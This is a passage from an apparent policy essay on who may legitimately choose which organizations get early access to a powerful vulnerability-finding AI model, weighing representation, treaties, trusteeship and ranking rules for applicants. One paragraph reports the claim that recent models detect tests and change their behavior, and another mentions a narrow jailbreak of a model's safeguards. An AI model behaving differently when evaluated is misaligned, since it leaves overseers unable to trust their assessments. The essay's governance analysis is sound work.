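The article came out on 3 June, and events soon supported it. On 12 June the US barred allies and rivals alike. On 25 and 26 June it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, and ten new partners joined, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Costa Rica. On the second day, Washington restored Mythos 5 to trusted American organizations only. A government that had joined in the hope of better treatment got none that week, though the US broke no promise, since Pax Silica isn't an agreement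 about access to models. The ban ended on 30 June for everyone, whether or not they had joined.

Coordination is less proven than Chatham House suggests. It relies on AI companies wanting customers' trust and a stable world to sell in, and Kenya and Peru can offer few customers. A group of countries could offer more, but its members may want different things. Anthropic's June list reportedly included organizations in India but none in Africa, so India has less reason than Kenya to use its influence to change how the list works. Even the EU, the most organized bloc, was not especially quick to get access. Organizations in seven of its member countries were reportedly on the list more than three months before ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed.

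Writers from developing countries disagree about what such a group should ask for. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha argues that poorer countries get less warning and less chance to test new models, and have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Nugraha proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, named after the Cold War group that joined neither side. Its members would run a shared warning system for banking, energy, telecommunications and public administration, and bargain together over testing and access.

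In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, are warier of access as a goal. They object to the assumption in UN discussions that more AI is always desirable, because that assumption draws attention away from who profits. They would rather see binding duties on AI companies and governments. An allocator that consulted only Nugraha's side would hear that it should admit more organizations, while Aneja and Gupta's side might tell it that a Kenyan clinic needs a warning and a working backup more than it needs Mythos.

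China is recruiting countries too, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 signed an agreement in July to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. For a country outside both camps, one clear advantage of a Chinese open-weight model over Mythos is that nobody can switch off a copy already running on the country's own computers. The country would still depend on China for the next version.

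### Financial regulators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. Citing the Financial Times, McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the board's members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system. Neither Anthropic nor the FSB commented publicly.

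Regulators are good spokesmen in some ways, because they can find out which suppliers their banks share, order banks to fix problems, and act for people who don't know they are at risk. But a briefing gives them information without any power over the list. The FSB can recommend practices to its members, but it can't require Anthropic to admit a payments company.

The FSB's membership is a more awkward problem because it includes officials from the US and China, which both run offensive hacking programs. Describing unpatched flaws to the whole board would reveal them to governments that could exploit them, while leaving China out would turn a global body into a group of allies. Anthropic could avoid the problem by describing only kinds of weakness until fixes are out, but honest regulators would then learn less than they need.

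The FSB also fails to represent many of the people most at risk. Neither Peru nor Kenya is in the G20, although the board consults non-members through regional groups. Central banks often supervise microfinance lenders and mobile-money companies only partly, and a financial regulator can't give useful advice about dialysis machines.

### The United Nations

The UN comes closest to including everyone, and it has two forums that might discuss early access. The larger is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organizers promised every government an equal seat. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists 163 country delegations, so about 30 of the UN's 193 members did not send one. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

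For a government without an AI industry, this was a rare chance to be heard. But the Dialogue had nothing to allocate, and early access to cyber models was not among its main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the two co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI holds promise if countries weigh the risks; gaps in computing power and skills limit who can benefit; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. If taken seriously, the last point would count against Anthropic and Washington settling the list between them, though it doesn't identify who else should settle it.

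Aneja and Gupta describe the US as absent from the Dialogue or on its edges, but Tanner and colleagues record a speech by a White House adviser, so it did take part at a low level. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot bind the US or China and will probably be most useful for helping other countries agree on shared terms and compatible ways to report incidents. That could indirectly help an allocator, who could more easily see where the need is greatest if countries such as Kenya and Peru recorded cyber incidents in the same way.

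The other forum, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, is a permanent body in which states discuss how they should behave in cyberspace. It held its organizational session at the end of March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the delegates weren't discussing early access, but their statements are still relevant to it. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records Rwanda's warning that without help to build capacity, its participation "remains symbolic rather than substantive". The Pacific island state of Nauru wanted the forum judged by how fair its process is and how easily small states can get its support. The African Union asked for regional organizations to have a central role in carrying out UN agreements.

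The Mechanism works by consensus, which several countries defended as the source of its legitimacy. Consensus protects Nauru from being outvoted, but it also lets any large state block a decision. The US had already announced that it would not support anything that created new binding obligations, and a rule on how American companies share their models would almost certainly create them.

The UN forums can currently give outsiders a seat but nothing more. Their nominally universal membership also leaves people unrepresented, since Taiwan has no seat and a delegation speaks only for whoever controls it. The most likely misuse is that an allocator sends an executive to Geneva for two days to take part in a panel, and later claims to have consulted the world.

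### Representing stakeholders instead of nations

All the bodies discussed so far represent people mainly by country. The political theorist Terry Macdonald argued in a 2008 book for representing them as stakeholders instead. Companies and international organizations, like states, can hold power that limits how people run their lives, and the people subject to the same power often live in many countries. In Macdonald's view, these people form a constituency of their own. A nongovernmental organization can represent them if they can authorize it to speak for them and can revoke that authority, whether by election or some other means.

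Representing people by shared interest rather than by country suits decisions about early access. Patients in Kenya, Peru and the Philippines whose hospitals run the same records program have the same interest in whether its maker gets early access to Mythos. Three health ministries would divide these patients by country and mix their interest with those of phone companies, armies and exporters.

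It is hard to find groups that meet Macdonald's condition. An association of rural lenders comes close if its members elect the board and can leave. Even then, it represents the lenders, and it represents their customers only as far as the two want the same thing. A digital-rights group that depends on foreign grants may know more about software, but villagers can't dismiss it. The group can still be an excellent critic, but it shouldn't claim to speak for the villagers, and an allocator shouldn't treat its approval as theirs.

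Civil society contributed the largest share of the written submissions for the Geneva meeting, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), coalitions that include the Latin American group published their own account of the meeting, with recommendations for the next session. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that 180 people from different sectors met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue to discuss human rights and AI. None of this is known to have added an organization to a list or removed one. Aneja and Gupta complain that evidence from affected communities remains an input to a process on terms set by high-level officials, and they want formal ways for that evidence to change the outcome.

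These groups are also easy to misuse. A company can invite groups it funds, and a government can set up its own. At the Global Mechanism, Sudan wanted outside groups to participate in ways that support the work of governments. That is reasonable in a forum of states, but it would also suit a government that wants to keep its critics quiet.

### Whom to consult first

An allocator who has a few weeks and time for perhaps ten serious conversations should first talk to people who have a lot at stake and no other way to be heard, who know things the allocator doesn't, and who could do little damage with what they learn. The European Commission and the large allied governments are easier to start with, because they have staff who deal with AI companies every week, but they will be heard anyway.

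The people who can speak for those affected are usually the ones who run essential services, such as hospital networks, or repair them after an attack, in countries that are slow to install security fixes. National incident response teams, which help organizations recover from attacks, know how long fixes take to reach small towns. Some of these teams work closely with spy agencies, though, and the allocator should find out which ones do. A regional body such as the African Union is a good place to ask next, mainly to learn whom the allocator has overlooked.

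| What the allocator needs to know | Whom to ask first | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which supplier's failure would stop patients getting treatment | Hospital networks | Ask engineers who have restored systems after an outage |
| How long fixes take to reach most machines | National incident response teams | Compare with internet scans that show which versions are running |
| Which small lenders share one supplier | Lenders' associations | Ask the central bank |
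| Whether a proposed recipient also hacks or spies on people | Digital-rights groups and security researchers | Look for published evidence and let the recipient reply |
| Whom the allocator has forgotten | Regional bodies | Ask a local group that disagrees with them |

A government could fairly object that it was elected and a hospital network wasn't. That matters if the allocator wants consent, because only governments can give anything like consent on behalf of a whole country. Whether the agreement of states would be enough to authorize the choice is a separate question. But being elected doesn't make a government better at identifying which program runs the dialysis ward. The allocator should still tell the government whom it is talking to, unless that would put those people in danger.

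Capture means that a representative has begun to serve the allocator, or itself, at the expense of the people it speaks for. It often shows in the recommendations. If a lenders' association nominates only the firms on its own board, or an allied government nominates only its arms makers, the allocator should look for a second source. Free credits or early access are another warning sign, because a group that has received them has something to lose by complaining. At least some of those consulted should have received neither. Another possible sign is that the same few people attend every consultation and no longer object to anything.

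Tokenism is the allocator's own fault and harder for it to notice. The simplest safeguard is to save a dated copy of the draft list and eligibility rules before consulting anyone, then compare them with the final versions. If ten conversations changed neither and the allocator can't explain why, it probably ignored what people told it.

Late notice and secrecy are also signs of tokenism. A hospital network that hears about the list two days before publication has no time to consult its members. If it has to keep the whole conversation confidential, it can't tell them afterwards what it asked for on their behalf, so they can't judge whether it spoke for them or how well.

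## Choosing a ground of authority without a world government

If Anthropic consulted ten well-chosen people, changed its list in response, and explained the result to all of them, it still wouldn't have the right to decide, because none of them could give it that right. The engineer from a Nairobi hospital network told Anthropic which supplier matters most, but nobody asked whether Anthropic should be choosing.

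A government's right to decide normally comes from its own citizens. No world government exists to grant that right for a choice that affects people everywhere, so theorists have looked for other grounds for authority.

### What a US statute would settle

Even a good US statute would not settle who may choose early defenders, because its mandate would come only from Americans. Anthropic said in June that it wanted a statutory process for blocking models. Suppose Congress also created an office to choose early defenders, with published criteria and court review. Americans would have elected the legislators who wrote the law and could elect others to repeal it, but the depositor in Lima could do neither, however fair the law was.

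Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that democracies have a deep flaw, at least for anyone who thinks that all people matter. A democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, not to everyone whose legitimate interests it seriously affects. A senator would be in trouble at the next election for making a hospital in Ohio wait so that one in Nairobi could go first, but not for making the Nairobi hospital wait.

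A statute could still give outsiders much more protection than the June executive order, which created no enforceable rights. It could require the office to weigh effects abroad and publish its reasons, and let a foreign hospital sue in an American court. But Americans would be granting these protections and could withdraw them. A mandate from Kenyans has to come through a procedure that Kenyans accept, such as a vote in their own parliament.

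A company can't create a mandate by improving its own procedures either. Meta, the social media company, set up a court-like Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that such bodies make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can't justify the company having the power in the first place. The same would be true of an appeals board at Anthropic. Abiri is concerned with whether people believe that power is rightful, but the argument also applies to whether it actually is.

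Abiri proposes making the rules for AI in institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative. That works well inside one country, but the institutions that Americans trust are foreign to nearly everyone else the early-access list affects.

### Treaties between states

If each country's institutions can speak for its people, the obvious next step is to base authority on agreement between countries. In the simplest version of this view, an international body is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent under international law. A stricter version would also require states to renew their consent from time to time.

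A treaty on early access could set up a small office to choose recipients, or it could let each member nominate ten organizations and require developers to admit any that passed a security check. Either would give Kenya a legal claim that consultation can't, because the United States would break international law if it ignored the terms.

Buchanan and Keohane's main objection is that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own people's rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Limiting the treaty to democracies helps, but two problems remain. The first is that weak states are often in no position to refuse. They have to belong to the World Trade Organization, for example, to take part effectively in the world economy. If Washington offered Kenya ten places on the list in return for accepting that Washington had the last word, Kenya would probably sign, but its signature would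 mostly be evidence of how badly it needed the places. The second is that voters are many steps removed from the decision. A Kenyan voter elects a parliament, the parliament approves a treaty, the treaty creates an office, and the office's staff choose the recipients, so the voter has hardly any influence on the choice.

A defender of treaties can reply that requiring every state's consent at least stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that it also gives every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states are the majority in most international bodies and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies. The June ban, which the United States imposed alone, supports this last point.

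Treaties have an advantage over a world vote when stakes are unequal. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes, which is rarely true worldwide. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that an association of states handles unequal stakes better because each state may decide whether to enter an agreement. Peru could join a treaty about banking software and stay out of one about something it doesn't use. But this freedom does little for a state that would be badly harmed by staying out.

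Treaties are also slow. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. States acted faster on the ozone layer, but Chesterman sees less agreement and less willingness to cooperate on AI. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none.

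The head start from an early model lasts about a year, so a treaty negotiated from scratch would come too late to authorize the list for that model. A treaty could authorize a standing procedure for later models, but even that looks unlikely for now, since the US has said it won't support new binding obligations in the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity.

### World democracy in small steps

A world electorate would avoid the problem of governments that don't speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane list what it would need and doesn't have: a political structure through which people could control global institutions, a worldwide public used to discussing common decisions, and agreement that global government is desirable. Elections wouldn't be enough without a free press, an active civil society and ways to stop officials abusing their power.

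In a 2014 article, Valentini responds to the slogan that there can be no global democracy without a global demos. She separates four things that critics might mean by "demos" and concludes that none of them gives a good reason to abandon the ideal of global democracy. This seems right, since most nations also began without a united public, and shared schools, newspapers and parliaments helped to create one. But the fact that global democracy is worth working toward doesn't give anyone authority in the meantime.

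Goodin suggested in a 2010 article that we look at how democracy began within states. Rulers first had to answer to a few people about a few things, and over time to more people about more things. Under Magna Carta in 1215, King John agreed that 25 barons could hold him to his promises. A similar first step for early access might be a panel of five national incident response teams from different regions, with the power to demand reasons and delay an admission for two weeks.

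The five teams might mostly look after their own countries, as the barons mostly looked after barons. Waiting for the group to grow by itself would also take too long, since England took 713 years to get from Magna Carta to equal voting rights for women. The panel's founding rules could speed this up by requiring a new member from an unrepresented region every six months. Goodin's path is good advice for designing a first step, but the panel would have only as much authority as the people behind it could give.

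### States as trustees for foreigners

Treaties and elections would give outsiders some control over the decision, whereas trusteeship leaves it with the state that already has the power and adds a duty to consider outsiders. Benvenisti (2011), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that a state holds its power in trust for humanity as well as for its own citizens. When its policies may affect people abroad, it should consider those people even if no treaty requires it to. Benvenisti (2013) compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbors by rivers or deserts, and states today to families in a crowded apartment building, where one family's plumbing can affect the others.

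On this view, before issuing the June order, the US government should have asked how a ban would affect foreign hospitals and whether a narrower one would be enough. It has published nothing to show that it did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A government can ask these questions quickly and still put its own people first when the danger is serious enough.

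The idea of trusteeship has an ugly history, because empires used it to justify ruling conquered peoples, supposedly for their own good. Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) replies that this version gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions that affect them, without permitting any state to intervene in another's affairs. That answers the worry about conquest, but a powerful state could still listen to foreigners and then do as it liked.

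Legal support for the theory is growing but thin. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports the theory in several ways, such as by rejecting the idea that a state's responsibilities are purely domestic. But the court was writing about fairness between generations, and its advisory opinions don't bind states. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on GlobalTrust, a European research project on the theory, goes further and concludes that existing law already imposes some duties toward outsiders, even where those duties aren't acknowledged. Even so, such duties would be far from enough for a hospital in Milan to win a case about Mythos.

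More fundamentally, trusteeship describes how to use power that someone already has. An ordinary trustee is appointed by someone and can be removed by a court, but nobody in Kenya appointed the US government or can dismiss it. Anthropic isn't a sovereign, so the theory covers it only by analogy. Anthropic could promise to weigh outsiders' interests as a trustee would, and that promise would be worth having, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic should have the power.

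### The view that only a state can have full legitimacy

Perhaps the search for a ground is a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in a 2005 article on global justice that the full standards of justice and legitimacy apply only within a state. In his view, a state owes its citizens reasons to accept its laws because it forces those laws on them and makes them in their name. People who share no state owe one another much less, though they must still respect basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or enslaved, and help people in desperate need.

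Nagel applied this to immigration, arguing that a country that turns foreigners away doesn't claim to act in their name or expect them to uphold its laws, so it only needs to show that it has respected their basic rights. This contradicts Abizadeh, who thinks foreigners should take part in decisions about the borders that keep them out. If Nagel is right, the hospital in Milan could ask whether the June ban endangered its patients' lives, but couldn't demand a part in the decision.

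*Global Justice in a Globalizing World* objects that theories like Nagel's consider only the coercion of the domestic state. It argues that global institutions and rules also form a coercive system that shapes people's life prospects everywhere, so everyone is entitled under it to at least a minimum of food, water, shelter, education and health care. Export controls on security tools could plausibly be part of such a system. A defender of Nagel would reply that a collection of separate rules with no single ruler isn't made in anyone's name.

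This dispute has limited importance here, because even if the objection succeeds, it gives the patient in Nairobi a claim to working health care, which is much less than a say in who gets Mythos. Nagel's view is also useful in practice, because it lets an allocator say that its choice was justified without claiming that outsiders authorized it. "Justified" here means that the allocator had good reasons and respected people's rights, and saying this would often be more honest than claiming authorization.

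Nagel also expected that powerful states would first create effective but illegitimate global institutions, and that demands for justice would later reform them. Early access has begun in roughly that way. But reform doesn't follow automatically, and an allocator shouldn't use Nagel's prediction to justify acting without legitimacy.

### A standard for institutions that nobody elected worldwide

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test that some real institutions could pass and bad ones would fail. If an institution passes, people have reason to support it, or at least not obstruct it, even when they disagree with a particular rule. Their test has these parts:

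1. **Acceptance by democratic states.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
2. **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.
3. **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no alternative that is feasible, morally acceptable and not too costly to adopt would provide significantly greater ones.
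4. **Integrity.** What it does broadly matches its declared procedures and goals.
5. **Openness to challenge.** It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, defends its important decisions in public, and lets people contest even who may hold it to account and for what.

Consent is only a strong presumption, because a democracy fighting an unjust war might refuse it for bad reasons. An institution has a stronger claim the more fully it meets the middle three conditions. *Governance and Legitimacy* (Keohane 2007) puts moral acceptability and comparative benefit first and treats failure on either as disqualifying.

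The standard was meant for bodies such as the WTO, so applying it to a company program like Project Glasswing or to a single government order stretches it somewhat. Keohane tentatively extended it to public-private partnerships, which Glasswing increasingly resembled as the US government became involved. In comments published with Keohane's lecture, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf suggests that global bodies can be held to looser standards than governments because they depend on national governments to carry out their decisions. Anthropic deals with organizations directly, so this argument for looser standards applies less to it.

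### Scoring Glasswing and the June directive

Democratic states showed plenty of interest in Glasswing, but that is weak evidence that they consented to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to admit ENISA and then told the European Commission. No government outside the US is known to have been able to approve or reject the program. Governments that wanted the model had to ask Anthropic for it, and the Commission later complained that the process was opaque. Glasswing therefore gets a partial mark at best.

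The directive does worse on this condition. An elected government issued it, but the condition concerns democratic states in general, and the order was aimed at citizens of other democracies. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a reversal by Washington. Canada's prime minister treated it as a warning about relying on American models. No other democracy is known to have agreed to it.

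Glasswing and the directive both probably meet the standard of moral acceptability. Turning down a hospital doesn't violate its patients' rights merely because Anthropic could have helped. Buchanan and Keohane call the opposite assumption "duty dumping", which means giving an institution a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The judgment on Glasswing would change if Anthropic knew that recipients were using the model to break into dissidents' phones. The directive's 18-day ban is hard to call a persistent violation, though nobody has published a count of the attacks the model might have prevented in that time.

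The case for Glasswing's benefits is strong if the alternative is doing nothing. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and a company may fairly cite such results in its defense. But the condition also requires a comparison with better arrangements. Anthropic could have run the same program with outsiders helping to write the criteria, which probably wouldn't have delayed it by many weeks. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A program that put more of its places and money into patching might have protected more people, but nobody can tell without figures for installed fixes by country.

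On the public evidence, the directive fails this condition. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. If other public models could do the same, as the company says, the ban deprived defenders of a tool but did little to hinder attackers. But this account comes from the company subject to the order, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share.

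Glasswing has done fairly well on integrity. In June, Anthropic said that it would admit more organizations in the US and abroad and expand its verification program, and by October it had opened applications to security teams. But the June list left out whole regions, although the project's stated aim was to secure the world's most important software. The model also went to a spy agency, which counts against Glasswing too. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA had the newer model until June. If the agency got it through the defenders' program and used it for espionage, the program wasn't what Anthropic said it was. Glasswing's record is cleaner if the agency got the model through a separate contract.

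The directive's scope didn't fit its apparent purpose. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos, which only approved organizations could use. ENISA lost its access too, as Constantin reported, and it is hard to see how cutting off a European cybersecurity agency would stop criminals or the Chinese military. Anthropic says the US government had helped it test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If so, the government could have raised its concerns with the company before banning the model.

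Both are weakest on openness. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic gave a general reason for its choices but declined to name the new organizations. Some secrecy is sensible while flaws remain unfixed, but permanent secrecy is harder to defend. Buchanan and Keohane compare it to a used-car seller refusing to let a mechanic look under the hood, which entitles buyers to suspect the worst. The October application tiers improved openness by letting organizations know what they could apply for. The directive's letter didn't give even Anthropic the specific reasons, so outsiders had none to challenge.

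| Condition | Glasswing | June directive | What could change the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by democratic states | Partial | Not met | Records of which governments objected or agreed |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Probably met | Probably met | Evidence of abuse by recipients, or of serious harm during the ban |
| Comparative benefit | Met against doing nothing, unproven against better designs | Not met on public evidence | Installed fixes by country; the government's own evidence |
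| Integrity | Mostly met | Poor | How the NSA got the model; the order's full reasoning |
| Openness to challenge | Poor in June, better since October | Not met | Reasons given to rejected applicants; a public defense of the ban |

On Keohane's ranking, Glasswing has a reasonable claim that others shouldn't obstruct it while they press for changes. The directive doesn't, unless the government's evidence was much stronger than Anthropic believed. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires an institution to keep doing better than feasible alternatives, including ones that nobody has built yet, so Glasswing's claim will weaken if a better design becomes feasible and Anthropic refuses to adopt it. This requirement is their answer to the possible objection that the standard is too lenient toward whoever acts first, because an institution with no rivals always looks better than nothing.

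That answer depends on outsiders being able to tell how well an institution is doing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure helps less as models become more capable, partly because recent models can detect tests and change their behavior. The ratings are one person's judgments of six cases, but the point about tests matters here. Publishing the recipients and criteria would show whether Anthropic chose fairly, but someone outside the company would need access to Mythos to check whether it was dangerous enough to restrict.

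### Necessity with an end date

In April Anthropic had a model that could find serious software flaws, and it had reason to think that others would soon have one too. There was no international body to hand the model to. On the necessity view, whoever can prevent a grave harm may act until a better arrangement exists. This view, which also applies to the earlier example of the passer-by with the buckets, best explains why Anthropic was entitled to start.

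Buchanan and Keohane allow something similar. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution might still be legitimate despite failing one or two of the three middle conditions if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct its failings. The last requirement is easy to forget during an emergency.

Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. A state can't use the plea if it helped cause the situation. A successful plea excuses the breach but doesn't give the state authority over anyone.

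Those rules are for states, but the one about causing the situation is awkward for Anthropic, which built the model that made the restrictions necessary. The company can reply that the danger was coming anyway, since it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A company that helped create a danger should still help defend against it, but it shouldn't be the only judge of when the danger has passed, and it should expect to pay for more of the defense.

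The strongest objection to necessity as a ground of authority is that emergencies last as long as the people in charge say they do. Others can also easily copy the argument. Chesterman recalls that some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as illegal but legitimate, and that Russia later cited such arguments to justify annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine. If Anthropic may choose the world's defenders because it developed the capability first, a Chinese company with the best model next year may do the same. An American allocator should therefore accept the limits it would want that company to observe.

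**The end date should apply to the power to choose, not just to each model.** Under the October terms, verified teams also get new models as they arrive, so there could always be one whose head start had only just begun. Anthropic's forecast on 2 June implies that the original emergency would be over by June 2027. If the company had promised at the time of the forecast that its power to pick among qualified applicants would end in June 2027, whatever models it had by then, outsiders would have had a commitment to hold it to. The security checks could continue after that date, but the company would no longer decide which of the applicants who pass them get in. Any extension should need the agreement of someone other than the allocator.

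**Authority based on necessity should be no wider than the emergency.** For a company, this means choosing who gets the model to find and fix flaws, and attaching only conditions that serve security. Necessity doesn't cover supplying spy agencies, which is a separate activity. A government with evidence about certain foreign users can restrict those users. The June directive covered every foreign national, so it would fail this test even if the danger was real.

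**The allocator should help build its successor.** In his lecture, Keohane reached different conclusions about two territories governed by outsiders. He thought the United Nations should keep control of Kosovo until there was a fair settlement for the Serb minority. He thought American troops should leave Iraq within a year, even though no good government was ready, because their presence kept causing injustices and was unlikely to improve things in the long run. This suggests that an allocator of early access may ask for a little more time if its successor would abandon some of the people at risk, but not if the main obstacle to a handover is the allocator's own wish to stay in charge.

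A duty to build a successor needs dates of its own. A company that started today could commit to something like this:

1. **By month 3,** publish the criteria and the number of applicants admitted and rejected by region, and provide money for a panel of outsiders that the company can't dismiss.
2. **By month 6,** let the panel see the applications, including rejected ones, under rules that protect unfixed flaws.
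3. **By month 9,** let the panel overturn decisions, except where the company can show a specific security risk.
4. **By month 12,** hand the panel the choice among applicants who pass the security check. If the panel isn't ready, admit everyone who passes, in an order fixed in advance by a published rule.

The panel would still lack a mandate from the people of Kenya or Peru. Governments could give it a partial one by approving its rules and renewing their approval each year, which is more realistic than negotiating a treaty during an emergency. Without the fallback in the fourth step, a company could keep its power by letting the panel fail.

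## Setting an order of access

A panel that took over the list from Anthropic would still need a rule for who gets access first. Security teams have been able to apply since October, but a new model can reach some organizations weeks before others. Until 6 October, only some verified US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

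### The 100-million test

Anthropic estimated in June that, for most of its 150 new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the only numerical criterion it has published, and since some partners fell short of it, it wasn't a strict entry requirement. Nobody outside the company can check how it counted, because it didn't name the partners.

The test is good at picking out software that many organizations share. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that one recipient was Okta, which manages logins for other companies. A flaw in a product like that could let attackers into thousands of businesses at once, and one fix protects all of them. Very large attacks may also deserve extra weight. The same engineers can help with a hundred attacks that each hit a million people in different months, but they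 can't help everyone at once if a single attack hits 100 million people on the same day.

However, the test excludes nearly everything that serves a single country. Only about sixteen countries have more than 100 million people. Kenya and Peru together have fewer than that, so a program that everyone in both countries used would still fail the test.

Software written for one organization can fail the test even in a huge country. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defense think tank MP-IDSA, explains that Indian banks build layers of specialized software around their central systems to meet their own needs. A large bank might pass, but a small one with the same kind of layered software would not, and fixes to Windows won't repair code that only the bank has.

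The test also excludes organizations with few users and no other defense. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong security or can't replace old systems that have no patches. It predicts that many organizations will move to cloud services run by the few companies with advanced access. Moving might make them safer, but those companies would then serve even more people and pass the test more easily next time.

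American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports the complaint that restricting access to a few US firms leaves all other systems exposed. The complaint is overstated for shared software but much closer to the truth for software that no partner maintains.

The October program doesn't appear to use a threshold. On its help page, Anthropic asks applicants to identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. A clinic's software supplier of any size can meet the first two conditions, but the suppliers that most need help may struggle to meet the third.

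### Five ways to rank applicants

**Number of people reached.** An allocator can estimate this number in an afternoon from customer lists and download counts, which helps when attackers may be only months behind. Ranking by it also favors shared software, whose fixes reach users in other countries for free. But the number doesn't measure how much access would help. A company with hundreds of security engineers and another developer's model might find most of the same flaws without access.

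To rank applicants by **added protection**, the allocator multiplies the number of people by how much access would cut their risk. This measure comes closest to the purpose of early access. But nobody knows the reduction in risk very well, and applicants, who know it best, have a reason to exaggerate it.

**Priority to the worst defended.** People who are already badly off arguably have a stronger claim to the same amount of help. But the allocator has to decide what "worst defended" means. A company that has ignored security for ten years is badly defended, but it may ignore the model's findings too. It makes more sense to give priority to people who have no other way to get the work done, such as through another supplier, a rival model or a national team.

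**Equal shares by country.** Giving one place to each of the UN's 193 members would have used up nearly all of the roughly two hundred places in June, leaving about seven for the makers of the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that everyone relies on. A small state like Nauru would probably have gained less from its own place than from one more fix to Windows. Allocating places by population would give India more than Nauru, but India and China together would get about a third of them. The argument for some minimum per country is that each would have at least one team able to examine local software and check the developer's claims for itself.

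**A lottery among equals.** *Exploring the ethics of genetic prioritisation for COVID-19 vaccines* quotes World Health Organization (WHO) guidance that permits either random choice or first come, first served when nothing relevant separates the candidates. A lottery is fairer for early access, because the first to apply will usually be companies that already have an account manager at Anthropic. Lobbying is also less likely to sway a lottery, and comparing later attacks on the winners and losers would give the allocator unusually good evidence of whether access works. The lottery should be limited to applicants with equal claims, since a draw among all applicants could pick a games studio over a water company.

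### An invented example with four applicants

Suppose four organizations apply. A cloud vendor reaches 400 million people, and access would cut each person's risk of suffering a serious attack by 2 percentage points. The expected number of people protected is 400 million × 0.02 = 8 million. In the last column, people with no substitute defense count twice. In this example, they are the customers of the mobile-money operator and the tax-software maker.

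| Applicant | People reached | Cut in risk | Expected people protected | With double weight for people with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud vendor | 400 million | 2 points | 8 million | 8 million |
| Mobile-money operator | 40 million | 15 points | 6 million | 12 million |
| Tax-software maker | 10 million | 30 points | 3 million | 6 million |
| Hospital network | 5 million | 10 points | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |

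A 100-million threshold admits only the vendor. The other three together would protect 9.5 million people, more than the vendor would, so if there is room for all four, a strict threshold loses over half of the possible benefit.

Ranking the four by reach gives the same order here as ranking them by added protection. The loss comes from the cutoff, and an allocator could avoid that loss by using reach to set the order of access but not to exclude anyone.

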